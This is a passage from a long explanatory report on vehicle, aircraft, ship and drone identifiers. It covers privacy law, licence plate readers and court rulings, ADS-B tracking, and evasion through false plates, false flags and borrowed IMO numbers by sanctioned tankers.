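The Act still lets licensed private investigators use the records, but only for one of the other permitted purposes. Schaeffer's killer had no such purpose, so an agency that helped him today would break the law if it knew why he was asking. Lying to the agency would be an offence under the Act, but a DMV clerk might have no way to spot the lie.

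### Two challenges at the Supreme Court

South Carolina sued to block the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, arguing that Congress could not give orders to a state's own officials. It won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *Reno v. Condon* (2000). Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the Act did not require states to pass laws or police their own citizens. He wrote that the Act "regulates states as the owners of databases" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2000, *Federal government can regulate state driver information*). States that sold drivers' information were taking part in interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate.

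The second case was about how broadly the exception for lawsuits applied. Trial lawyers in South Carolina used freedom-of-information requests to get the names and addresses of car buyers. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Maracich v. Spears* (2013), they then wrote to more than 34,000 of them, seeking clients for a lawsuit against car dealers. Some recipients sued the lawyers.

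The Supreme Court (2013) ruled against the lawyers by five votes to four. The majority thought the words "in connection with" a lawsuit could cover almost anything unless the Court set a limit, and that seeking clients fell outside that limit. Russell (2013) writes in *Details*, a commentary on the ruling, that lawyers could still use the records to judge whether a claim had merit or to find witnesses. The lower courts had to decide whether the "predominant purpose" of the letters was to recruit clients.

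Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that the lawyers had a particular lawsuit in hand, which was what the exception described. Her reading of the words was more natural, but the majority's limit fits better with the rest of the Act, which requires a company to get each driver's consent before sending bulk mailings. At $2,500 for each of 34,000 letters, the lawyers could have owed $85 million.

The Act has no specific exception for the press. In 2015 a federal appeals court in Chicago let police officers sue the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which had published their heights, weights, and months and years of birth from motor vehicle records. The newspaper had used these details to question whether a police line-up was fair. The court held that the First Amendment did not protect the newspaper. This is a drawback of the Act, because the reporters were investigating the police, not stalking anyone.

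After 1994 the plate was still visible to everyone, but a stranger needed a listed reason to look up the owner's name. This made the plate a pseudonymous identifier, which Hadfield and colleagues also propose for AI agents.

### Cameras turn the plate into a record of movement

Closing the register protects a driver only if the number reveals little by itself. That was broadly true while a person had to read each plate, write it down and look it up. Automatic plate readers have changed this. *Automated License Plate Readers*, by Shelley, Finzen and Klaassen, explains that a camera photographs a passing plate, and software converts the image into characters and attaches the time, date and location. A central computer then compares the number with lists of wanted plates, such as those of stolen cars.

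The computer usually keeps every plate for a time, including those not on a list. If it deleted the unlisted plates, the system would do little more than an officer who had memorised the list. An officer can type in a plate and see where and when cameras recorded it, which may show where the driver lives, worships or sees a doctor. The officer can do this without the driver's name, so the 1994 Act offers little protection. The Act covers records about licences, titles and registrations, and a camera's log of passing cars seems to fall outside it.

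Plate readers are now common. LAPPA's *Model Automatic License Plate Recognition System Act* (2026), a draft law for state legislators, cites a 2020 survey in which every police department serving more than a million people used them. *EFF’s State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that AI and data sharing between police forces have linked local cameras into a nationwide tracking network.

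Police use the network to find stolen cars and missing people. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, notes that defenders cite studies suggesting that the readers reduce car theft, but he also describes numerous cases of officers using them to stalk women. The law that followed Schaeffer's murder would not have stopped those officers, because they already had access. More than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew their contracts for the cameras.

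In May 2025, officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The search covered states where abortion is legal. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that the officers wanted to get her to a hospital.

### The courts divide

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant for anything that counts as a search. Courts had long held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public roads, where anyone can see them. But in 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records, because they reveal all of a person's movements. Judges have since had to decide whether using plate records is more like seeing a car on the road or tracking a phone.

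Norfolk, Virginia, had 176 license-plate cameras from Flock Safety, the best-known supplier. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over the cameras, which recorded their cars 475 and 325 times over about four months in 2025, according to Courthouse News, or nearly four times a day for Schmidt. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled for the city because cameras at fixed points could not follow everything the two drivers did. The judge left open whether a denser network would change the result.

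Schmidt and Arrington appealed. In June 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of old phone locations held by technology companies. On 1 October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara Hill, applied the same reasoning to plates. *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes the case. A deputy sheriff saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling, noticed her California plate, searched Flock's national database and found about 50 sightings of her car in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

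Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. She accepted that the cameras gave less detail than a phone, but objected that police could build a record of anyone's whereabouts over a long period and use it for any purpose. The deputy had no warrant and, in her view, no apparent reason for the search except the California plate.

In November an Alabama judge, Bill Lewis, rejected her reasoning in the case of a man accused of taking a minor across a state line for sex. Lewis held that the database provides only "a snapshot" of a car's location at a particular time, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). He said he had to rule on the existing facts, without guessing what Flock's cameras might do later.

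Lewis has the stronger case under existing law, since most courts have ruled his way. However, "snapshot" poorly describes 50 sightings in a month, or Schmidt's 475. Both judges could be right about a single sighting and still disagree about how many amount to a search. Neither ruling binds other courts, but the Norfolk appeal may produce one that binds courts in several states.

### How long may police keep a plate?

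Legislators can pass laws to settle questions the courts have left open. In 2025, lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted laws, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states* (2025). California's governor vetoed a bill that year, and the legislature dropped another in 2026, its fifth failure, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

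More states acted in 2026. State of Surveillance's *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)* (2026) lists new statutes in Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey, and puts the total at 28 states. The time limits vary enormously:

| State | How long an agency may keep an ordinary plate record |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Virginia, Washington, Connecticut | 21 days |
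| California | 60 days for the Highway Patrol; other agencies publish their own limit |
| Arkansas | 150 days, or 60 for private landowners and businesses |
| Colorado | 3 years, under a rule for government surveillance footage in general |
| Alabama | 5 years |
| New York | No statute |

Most of these laws let police keep a record for longer if it is evidence in a case. Civil liberties groups in New York want a 48-hour limit (Campbell 2026, *NY civil liberties groups push for 48-hour limit*). Flock's own standard is 30 days, according to Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment*.

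New Hampshire's three-minute limit is long enough to check a plate against a list of stolen cars, but leaves no history to search. A 21-day limit is more of a compromise. Under it, the Oklahoma deputy would have got three weeks of Kyle's movements instead of a month, and three weeks might have been enough.

For this reason the newer laws also restrict searches. The Code of Virginia's *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies* allows police to search only in a criminal investigation, or to look for missing people and for victims or suspects in human trafficking. It also lets them receive alerts about stolen cars and wanted people. Officers must enter a purpose and a case number for each search, and the system keeps that log for two years. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and prosecutors cannot use evidence from an improper search. Virginia also forbids police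 to share the records with other states' or federal databases.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) has similar rules and goes further. Agencies may not collect plate data around schools, places of worship, courts, food banks or clinics that provide protected care such as abortion. They need a warrant to get plate records from a private company. They must also register their plate-reading cameras with the attorney general and may not use unregistered ones.

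Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has considered whether police interfere with a driver's rights as soon as a camera photographs the plate. In 2008 it struck down plate-reading laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein because they were too vague about when police could use the cameras. But it held then that there was no interference if the computer checked the plate at once and immediately deleted it when there was no match.

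The court reversed its position in December 2018, in a challenge to a Bavarian law. It held that every scan interferes with the driver's right to control personal data, even if the computer finds no match and deletes the plate immediately. The judges reasoned that people in a free society should generally be able to travel without the state recording them or making them prove their honesty. Police could still use the cameras, but only for sufficiently serious purposes, and the court struck down parts of Bavaria's law that did not meet this test. Under this approach, even keeping a plate for three minutes, as New Hampshire allows, would need a justification.

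### Aircraft transmit their own number

A closed register gives car owners some privacy, but the register of American aircraft has traditionally been open. Most aircraft in busy airspace now transmit an identity by radio that anyone can look up there.

That identity is a 24-bit address, 24 ones and zeros stored in the aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers air traffic control. ICAO gives each country a block of the 16,777,216 possible addresses. Engineers write an address as six hexadecimal characters, using the letters A to F as extra digits. American addresses begin with A.

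For an American aircraft, the address follows from the registration mark. The FAA in effect lists every possible N-number in a fixed order and gives the first one, N1, the address A00001. An N-number has up to five characters after the N, the last one or two of which may be letters, and it never includes the letters I or O. To find the address of N12345, count the marks ahead of it in the list:

| Marks that come before N12345 | Number |
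|---|---|
| N1, alone or with one or two letters | 1 + 24 + 576 = 601 |
| All marks that begin N10 or N11 | 2 × 10,111 = 20,222 |
| N12, alone or with one or two letters | 601 |
| All marks that begin N120, N121 or N122 | 3 × 951 = 2,853 |
| N123, alone or with one or two letters | 601 |
| All marks that begin N1230, N1231, N1232 or N1233 | 4 × 35 = 140 |
| N1234, alone or with one letter | 25 |
| N12340 to N12344 | 5 |
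| Total | 25,048 |

N12345 is therefore number 25,049 in the list, which is 61D9 in hexadecimal, so the aircraft's address is A061D9. The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who picks up the address by radio can work out the N-number and look up the owner.

Since January 2020 the FAA has required aircraft in most busy airspace to use Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). The aircraft finds its position by satellite and transmits it about twice a second, along with its height, speed and address. These transmissions give air traffic controllers a more precise picture than radar does and let pilots see other aircraft nearby. The signal is unencrypted because any aircraft, from any country, may need to read it to avoid a collision.

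Hobbyists can read it too, with a receiver that costs a few tens of dollars. Thousands of them send their data to websites such as Flightradar24, FlightAware and ADS-B Exchange, which combine it into live maps and keep the history. The aircraft reports its own position to everyone within range, so tracking it doesn't require a network of police cameras.

### Who wants to follow a private jet

The best-known tracker is Jack Sweeney, who as a student in Florida ran an account that posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet. Musk offered him $5,000 to stop. In December 2022, after buying Twitter, Musk said that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son, and the company suspended the account. *The Washington Post* reported that the incident happened about a day after the account's last post on the jet, so the account is unlikely to have led anyone to the car. Sweeney later resumed his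 posts with a 24-hour delay. Lawyers for the singer Taylor Swift, who has had several stalkers, also demanded that he stop tracking her aircraft.

The fear is reasonable even if that example was weak. A stalker can use a live map to see which airport a person will leave in the next half-hour. Companies worry instead that rivals will draw conclusions from where their executives fly. Strohmeier, Smith and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Real First Class?*, using the flights of 36 listed companies. They found seven takeovers in which the buyer's jet had visited the target, on average 61 days before the announcement. They also followed 542 government aircraft and found 18 meetings that governments had not made public.

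Journalists value flight data because it can reveal what the register doesn't. In 2015 the Associated Press traced at least 50 surveillance aircraft over American cities to the FBI, which had registered them to at least 13 fictitious companies. The register alone would have been of little use in cases like this, because the names in it were false, but the pattern of flights gave the aircraft away. Investigators followed Russian businessmen's jets in 2022 as governments imposed sanctions. In 2023 ProPublica used flight records in its reports on trips that Justice Clarence Thomas had taken on a wealthy donor's jet without disclosing them.

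A delay like Sweeney's would hide an aircraft's current location, which is mostly what owners want, and still give reporters the past locations they mostly need. But it would be hard to impose a delay on thousands of volunteers with their own receivers.

### From a blocking list to a temporary address

Before ADS-B, tracking sites relied mostly on a data feed from the FAA, so owners could hide an aircraft by asking the agency to leave it out. NBAA, the business aviation association, helped run the list of blocked aircraft. In 2010, after a court rejected NBAA's attempt to keep the list secret, ProPublica obtained and published it. The next year the government tried to limit blocking to owners with a proven security threat, but within months Congress made it available to all owners again.

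The FAA now calls the scheme Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed. Websites that receive the agency's feed must agree to hide the aircraft on the list. The scheme doesn't affect websites that rely only on their volunteers' receivers, and ADS-B Exchange became known for showing everything it received.

The FAA therefore began to offer a temporary address in 2020, under a programme called Privacy ICAO Address. An owner with an American registration and suitable equipment applies online. The FAA checks the aircraft's record and issues an address that does not lead to its N-number. The owner has the transponder reprogrammed, usually by an avionics workshop, and makes a flight so the FAA can confirm that it transmits correctly. The aircraft must also replace its N-number as a radio call sign with one from an outside company.

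Controllers still see a unique address, and the FAA knows whose it is. Owners can change the address after 20 business days but may use it only in American airspace, so a jet that flies to London has to switch back to its permanent address.

Observers can often work out which aircraft is behind a temporary address. Suppose a jet is known to be based at a small airport in Texas. Its usual address stops appearing, and a few days later an aircraft takes off from the same runway using an address that matches no registered aircraft. The signal includes the aircraft's size class, which narrows the possibilities. The unknown jet then flies to the places the owner usually visits. Somebody at the airport can remove any remaining doubt by photographing the N-number on its side and comparing the time with the map. This links the owner to every past flight under that address, and to every future one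 until the FAA issues a new address.

Musk's jet used a temporary address, but Sweeney kept tracking it. Musk argued that the account must therefore have relied on non-public information, but anyone could receive the jet's signals and watch the airports. The programme works better for owners whom nobody is trying to follow.

### The 2024 law

Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 requires the FAA to block the registration number and similar details of private aircraft on noncommercial flights from public display when the owner asks. It also gives private owners the right to have their names and addresses withheld from the public register, which the FAA introduced more than a year before the deadline. In April 2025 the agency asked for comments on hiding the details of all private owners by default.

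People in the industry had practical reasons to object. A mechanic may need to reach an owner about a faulty part, and a buyer wants to know that the seller owns the aircraft. Secrecy could also make it harder to notice false entries like the ones the aircraft broker forged to get a bank loan. If the FAA made secrecy the default, it could reduce these problems by giving access to people with a good reason, as the 1994 Act does for cars.

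Section 803 also lets owners who attest to a safety or security need apply for a permanent new address. They must change the N-number to match, so the formula would still connect the two. Congress therefore told the FAA to plan how it might separate addresses from registration numbers. A listener could then no longer calculate the N-number from the address, but could still follow the same address from airport to airport.

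The Act's requirement that the FAA hide an aircraft's details does not cover the legally required markings on its body. An owner who has taken every other privacy step must still display the number on the side of the aircraft.

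## 2002 to 2026: false plates, silent ships and borrowed numbers

The owner of a private jet can legally hide by asking the FAA for a temporary address. Drivers avoiding tolls and shipowners avoiding sanctions have to break the law to hide, and they do so in four main ways.

| Kind of evasion | On the road | At sea | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identifier | A car without plates | A ship whose crew has switched off its radio identity | There is nothing to read |
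| Obscured identifier | A plate under a tinted cover | A ship that sends its real number with a false position | Nobody can connect the number to the vehicle |
| Forged identifier | A made-up paper tag | A certificate from a fake registry | No honest register entry stands behind it |
| Another vehicle's identifier | A copied plate | The number of a scrapped ship | The register leads to somebody else |

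### Hidden plates in New York

A driver who crosses a toll bridge in New York City without an electronic tag gets a bill in the post, because a camera photographs the plate and the toll authority looks up the owner. Speed cameras work the same way, as does the toll introduced in January 2025 for driving into the busiest part of Manhattan. No officer stands at the gantry, so a driver who covers or removes the plate usually gets through free. A panel set up by the Metropolitan Transportation Authority estimated that the authority lost $46 million to toll evasion in 2022, a figure that includes drivers who had readable plates but ignored the bill.

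New York responded by putting officers back on the road. In March 2024 the state and the city formed a task force to stop "ghost cars", which have missing, hidden or fake plates, at bridges and tunnels. It impounded thousands of cars. The legislature also raised the fines for obscured plates and let police confiscate the covers. These measures work on the cars that officers stop, but officers can't watch the roads continuously as cameras do.

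Unpaid fines are a separate weakness. The city can clamp a car whose owner owes more than $350 in overdue fines, but only if it finds the car parked on a street. It has even less power over drivers from other states, because New York State can suspend only the registrations it issued. The law that Kane challenged in 1916 helped injured people sue such drivers, but a lawsuit over a $50 camera fine would cost more than it recovered.

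### Texas lets dealers print the tags

Texas car dealers used to print a paper tag through a state website for each car they sold, so that the buyer could drive while waiting for metal plates. The state did little to check who the dealers were. People obtained dealer licences under false names, printed tags in bulk and sold them online to drivers who had never bought a car from them. Federal prosecutors in Houston accused three people of selling more than 580,000 tags. Many Texas tags turned up in New York.

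The state's own system had issued these tags, so an officer could find them in the state's records. But the entry might contain a false name or a car the dealer had never owned. In November 2022, a police officer in Grand Prairie, near Dallas, died in a crash while pursuing a car with a fake tag.

Texas first tried to control the dealers. A 2021 law let the motor vehicle department limit how many paper tags each one could print, and from September 2022 applicants for dealer licences had to give fingerprints. In 2023 the legislature voted to abolish paper tags, and since 1 July 2025 dealers have handed over metal plates with the car. The move to metal plates was probably the more important change, because a sham dealer with a printer could make unlimited tags, whereas the state can count its stock of plates. Chicago had switched to city-made plates in 1904 for much the same reason.

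### Cloned plates in Britain

In Britain, criminals clone the number plate of a car that resembles their own. Because the number is genuine, when a camera records it, the fine goes to the registered keeper of the original car, for a road they have never driven on. Transport for London cancelled 36,794 penalty notices because of cloning in 2023, up from 22,450 in 2021, according to figures obtained by the RAC, a motoring organisation. The number of misdirected fines is probably higher, since some keepers will have paid or failed to convince anyone that their number had been cloned.

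The weak point is again the plate suppliers. DVLA issues the numbers, but private businesses make the plates. These businesses must register with DVLA and check each buyer's identity and right to the number. There are tens of thousands of them, however, and a buyer with no right to a number needs to find only one that skips these checks.

After a plate has been cloned, the keeper can prove that the car was elsewhere, and DVLA can give it a new number. Police cameras can also detect cloning if they record the same number at two distant places within minutes, but they don't show which car has the false plates. To find out, an officer has to stop a car and compare its VIN with the register.

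### Ships that broadcast their identity

Most large ships transmit their identity by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). An amendment to the convention on safety at sea required AIS on passenger ships and, on international voyages, cargo ships of at least 300 gross tons, starting with new ships on 1 July 2002. The conference that required IMO numbers on hulls also brought forward the AIS deadline for older ships to the end of 2004.

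AIS resembles the ADS-B system on aircraft. A transmitter sends the ship's position, course and speed every few seconds while it is under way, and its name and IMO number every few minutes. Each message carries a nine-digit radio number, the MMSI, whose first three digits identify the flag state. Other ships use the signals to avoid collisions. Coastguards and hobbyists receive them on shore, and satellites now receive them in mid-ocean, so anyone with a subscription can follow a tanker around the world.

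A receiver cannot verify a ship's AIS message, because somebody on board enters the name and IMO number and the message carries no digital signature. In June 2021, tracking sites showed two NATO warships, the British *Defender* and the Dutch *Evertsen*, approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Webcams showed both moored in Odesa at the time.

The rules also let a captain switch AIS off if transmitting would endanger the ship, for example by exposing it to pirates. A gap in a ship's track is therefore worth asking about but doesn't prove an offence.

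A false position can be more useful to a smuggler than silence, because a plausible track doesn't attract attention the way a gap does. In 2023 *The New York Times* reported that the tanker *Cathay Phoenix* had broadcast a position off Japan while satellite images showed it loading oil at the Russian port of Kozmino. Satellite images are a good test of a ship's signal because they can show whether the ship is at the position it broadcasts.

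False identities also appear in ships' signals. S&P Global (2025), which issues IMO numbers, examined 30 days of transmissions and found suspect signals from vessels reporting lengths over 200 metres. Many of these signals appeared on the high seas, where a ship of that size would normally need an IMO number.

### The fleet that carries sanctioned oil

In December 2022, the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil sold above a set price. Exporters turned to what is often called the shadow fleet, made up of old tankers with obscure owners and little connection to the West. Some tankers that carry Iranian and Venezuelan oil use the same methods.

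Estimates of the fleet's size depend on what analysts count. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research centre, covers ships that carried Russian oil in a given month. It counted 285 tankers in October 2026. The 184 that belonged to the shadow fleet carried 3.6 million of the 5.4 million barrels that Russia exported by sea each day, and 93% of these 184 tankers were more than 15 years old. Ukrainian military intelligence lists 854 tankers, according to Euromaidan Press' *More than half shadow fleet's oil tankers are corroding toward disaster* (2026). The tracking company Windward counts more than 2,100 vessels across all sanctioned trades, according to Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* (2026).

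KSE could not give a destination for 47% of the shadow fleet's shipments in October, or for 61% of the volume the fleet loaded in the Baltic. Ships switching off or faking their signals may explain part of this, though cargoes still at sea would have the same effect.

### Flags that nobody granted

A ship flies a false flag if it claims to be registered in a country that has not registered it. Open registries, by contrast, do register the ships of foreign owners who pay to use their flags. The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem of false flags at IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 vessels using its flag without permission, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*.

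Some owners may be dealing with a fake registry rather than a real government. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*, describes criminals who set up such registries with their own websites and forged documents, sometimes in the name of countries that run no international register. Malawi, which has no coast, became the most common false flag in the Russian oil trade. Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil* reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish research group, found 24 tankers that had used Malawi's flag, all of them under sanctions.

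A tanker flying a false flag has no state to inspect it. According to CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), the false flag also voids the tanker's insurance, so taxpayers in the nearest coastal country could have to pay for an oil spill.

The published counts seem to contradict each other, partly because they measure different things:

| Source and date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CREA, January to September 2025 | 113 | Ships that carried Russian oil and flew a false flag at some point |
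| Windward, end of March 2026 | 290 | Tankers in international trade, whatever their cargo |
| IMO, April 2026 | 529 | Ships of all kinds in its database |
| IMO, November 2026 | 587 | The same database |
| Windward, September 2026 | 0 | Falsely flagged tankers that loaded Russian oil |

The last figure comes from Windward's analysis, reproduced in FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). That month was the third in a row without such a cargo. False flags have therefore largely disappeared from the Russian oil trade while becoming more common in IMO's worldwide records. Some of the worldwide rise may reflect better reporting, since IMO's database labels a ship "false flag" only after the country concerned has confirmed that it did not register the ship.

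In April 2026, the IMO approved its first guidelines on ship registration, which ask registries to check applicants and keep accurate records of owners. Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* notes that no binding international framework covers registration, so a government that wants the fees can ignore the guidelines. They may help honest registries, but they will not stop people who forge certificates on fake websites.

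### The number of a dead ship

The *Bow Clipper* was a Norwegian chemical tanker built in 1995. A yard at Alang in India broke it up in 2025. In 2026 its name and IMO number, 9047518, began to appear on voyages through the Strait of Hormuz.

The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worked with TankerTrackers.com, a firm that follows oil shipments, and traced the signal to another tanker of about the same size. In *Iran-Linked Tanker Used a Norwegian Ship's ID*, Teige (2026) identifies it as the *Rich Starry*, which the US Treasury had sanctioned in March 2023 and which had also claimed Malawi's flag. Teige looked up both ships' numbers in a commercial database. The *Rich Starry*'s own number returned a sanctions match, but the *Bow Clipper*'s returned no match and a new ship name, *Bon Vy*, so the false identity seems to have entered the database as well.

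The check digit at the end of every IMO number did not help, because 9047518 is a genuine number and passes the test. Some operators invent numbers instead, according to Lloyd's List. These are easier to expose, because anyone who looks one up will find no such ship.

Using a scrapped ship's number has become more common. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) found the numbers of 46 scrapped tankers in use, up from 19 a year earlier. In January 2026, a tanker under US sanctions broadcast a scrapped ship's number as it sailed through the English Channel, according to RUSI's *Russian 'zombie' tanker sanctioned by US sails through English Channel* (2026).

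Port inspectors should be able to catch such a ship, since they can go aboard. NRK examined three years of inspection records and found that at least 17 ships using the identities of scrapped vessels had gone through 28 inspections, 20 in China and eight in Malaysia. The inspectors stopped none of the ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Zombie Tankers Are Avoiding Detection in Port State Inspections*. The Malaysian authorities have opened an internal investigation. The Chinese authorities did not reply to NRK.

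The ships may have carried very good forged papers, as NRK suggested, but inspectors can also read the number on a ship's steel and check it against the register, which records when a ship has been sent for scrapping. Either the operators had altered the steel as well, or the inspectors did not make this check. The Norwegian Shipowners' Association has asked IMO to act, though the 28 inspections suggest that port officials would have caught more of these ships if they had applied the existing rules.

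### Sanctions lists that use the number

Governments identify the ships they sanction by IMO number. The schedule in the Government of Canada's *Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2026) gives each ship's number first, then its name, type and year built. Britain has sanctioned 655 ships and the EU 677, according to EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*.

The permanent IMO number has worked as IMO intended. CREA found 134 ships that changed flag within three months of a sanctions listing, and none escaped the sanctions that way. Analysts can also follow ships from flag to flag. KSE traced 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty had come from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already moved to another register, mostly Russia's.

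Lists by number have a cost, however. They make a clean number valuable, which is presumably why the *Rich Starry*'s operators wanted one.

A sanctions listing does not stop a ship by itself. Windward found that listed ships carried 55% of Russia's oil in September 2026, and 63% of its crude. A listing matters to banks, insurers and ports that obey the sanctions, and the shadow fleet exists to avoid dealing with them. However, USM's *More than half of tankers sent for scrapping are sanctioned vessels* (2026) cites figures from the shipbroker Clarksons showing that owners had sold 22 listed tankers for scrap in 2026, or 58% of the year's tanker recycling. Most of the fleet is old enough to scrap anyway, so sanctions probably hastened many of these sales but were not their only cause.

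### Ports and insurers

The EU closes its ports to listed ships, and Western insurers will not cover them. These measures would have severely limited a fleet that depended on EU ports or Western insurance. But by January 2026, tankers with an owner, operator, flag or insurer from the G7 and its allies carried only 23% of Russia's crude exports, according to S&P Global.

The rest found other ports and other insurers. China took 30% of the shadow fleet's oil in October 2026 and India 15%. Russian companies insured 78 of the 184 ships, and 70 of those 78 were already under sanctions. In the 1760s, an underwriter at Lloyd's could keep a bad ship out of business because shipowners had few other places to buy insurance. Russia's government, however, wants these ships to sail. It is unclear whether its insurers could pay for a large oil spill, and coastal countries have little power to find out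 in advance. Norway asks foreign tankers that pass through its economic zone for proof of insurance, but they can refuse.

The refusals did raise costs, since old ships, obscure insurers and long detours are expensive. They did not stop the oil.

### The right to board a ship with no flag

On the high seas, only a ship's flag state can normally send officers aboard. One exception in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a ship that it has reasonable grounds to suspect of having no nationality. A false flag therefore exposes a ship to boarding by foreign navies in a way that genuine registration with a lax state does not.

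Governments seldom used this power against tankers until 10 December 2025, when the United States seized the *Skipper* off Venezuela. The supertanker had falsely claimed to be from Guyana. Within about eight weeks, American and European forces had intercepted nine stateless tankers, according to Schuler (2026). French forces seized the *Grinch* in the Mediterranean in January, and Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, which sailed under Cameroon's flag, in the English Channel on 14 June (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). European countries have seized more than a dozen tankers in 2026.

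On 1 December 2026, Spanish sailors from an EU naval mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea. They photographed its registration papers, confirmed after further enquiries that it had no valid flag, and let it go. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that the treaty allows a warship to check a ship's nationality, but this alone does not allow it to seize the ship over sanctions. The navy needs another legal ground, usually from national law. The mission said its findings could support new sanctions or action by officials at the ship's next port.

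Three days later, ministers and officials from about 40 countries met in Paris and promised to board more ships. gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries joined France and Britain in the agreement, while EU Insider counts 17 states, Ukraine and the EU as signatories. The statement creates no new legal powers. MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports that European navies are short of ships and crews, so they can stop only a small share of the tankers that pass.

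### Tankers move to the Russian flag

A few boardings had a large effect on which flags the tankers flew. Russia registered 14 such ships in the five months to October 2025 and six more in November. In the six weeks from the start of December it registered 26, most of them after the seizure of the *Skipper*, according to Bloomberg's *Dark Fleet Seeking Russian Protection as US Seizes Oil Tankers* (2026). One crew painted a Russian flag on the hull of the *Bella 1* while the US Coast Guard was chasing it. Russia registered the ship as the *Marinera*, but American forces seized it anyway in January.

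The move slowed in the spring, and RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?* suggested that Russia might not want the whole fleet. The move then sped up again, and another 86 ships joined the Russian register between the start of July and early October, according to Lloyd's List data in FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). By October, Russian-flagged ships carried 44% of the shadow fleet's oil.

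The boardings therefore made false flags too risky for Russia's oil trade, which years of complaints at IMO had not done. The tankers that switched to the Russian flag now have a real flag state that is legally responsible for their safety and crews. This clearly improves identification, but it sets back the governments trying to stop the oil, because a warship generally needs Russia's consent to board a Russian ship on the high seas, and the Russian navy has begun to escort some of the tankers.

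European governments have more freedom to act in their own ports and over their own companies. In November the European Commission proposed listing more than 70 further tankers and banning ships insured in Russia, which would bar 78 of October's tankers whatever flag they flew. All 27 member states have to agree, and some object to parts of the package.

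## 2015 to 2026: drones have to broadcast an identity

The United States has tried to connect drones to their owners in two steps, first with a register in 2015 and then with a compulsory radio signal called Remote ID. Ships that transmit AIS and aircraft that transmit ADS-B are mostly expensive machines with trained crews, whereas a drone may cost a few hundred dollars and may have been built from parts by its owner. Its pilot is also often out of sight of anyone the drone endangers.

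### Five dollars and a number

American law already required owners to register an aircraft before flying it, and the FAA counted drones as aircraft. In practice the agency had not made hobbyists register, while businesses had to use paper forms designed for aeroplanes. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) estimated that hobbyists had flown 200,000 small drones in 2014 and that Americans would buy 1.6 million more in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Reports of dangerous flights had more than doubled since February. The US Forest Service had counted 13 wildfires that year at which suspected drones got in the way of firefighting aircraft, up from four the year before.

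The FAA published its rule on 16 December 2015 without the usual consultation and put it into effect five days later, in time for Christmas. The rule covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms). An owner aged 13 or over registered online with a name, an address and an email address, paid $5 and marked the drone with the number the FAA issued. Registration lasted three years. Owners who failed to register risked up to three years in prison, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*.

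A business had to register each drone separately and give its make, model and any serial number. A hobbyist got one number for all their drones, so it identified the owner but not the drone. This kept the process quick and cheap. The FAA put the cost of the online system at $56 million up to 2020, compared with $383 million for continuing with paper. It also wanted to use registration to teach safety rules to new owners, most of whom knew nothing about aviation.

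### A hobbyist wins, briefly

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Washington, D.C., challenged the rule under section 336 of a 2012 law, which barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft. The FAA argued that registration was an existing requirement it had only begun to enforce, and that it served the 2012 law's aim of improving safety.

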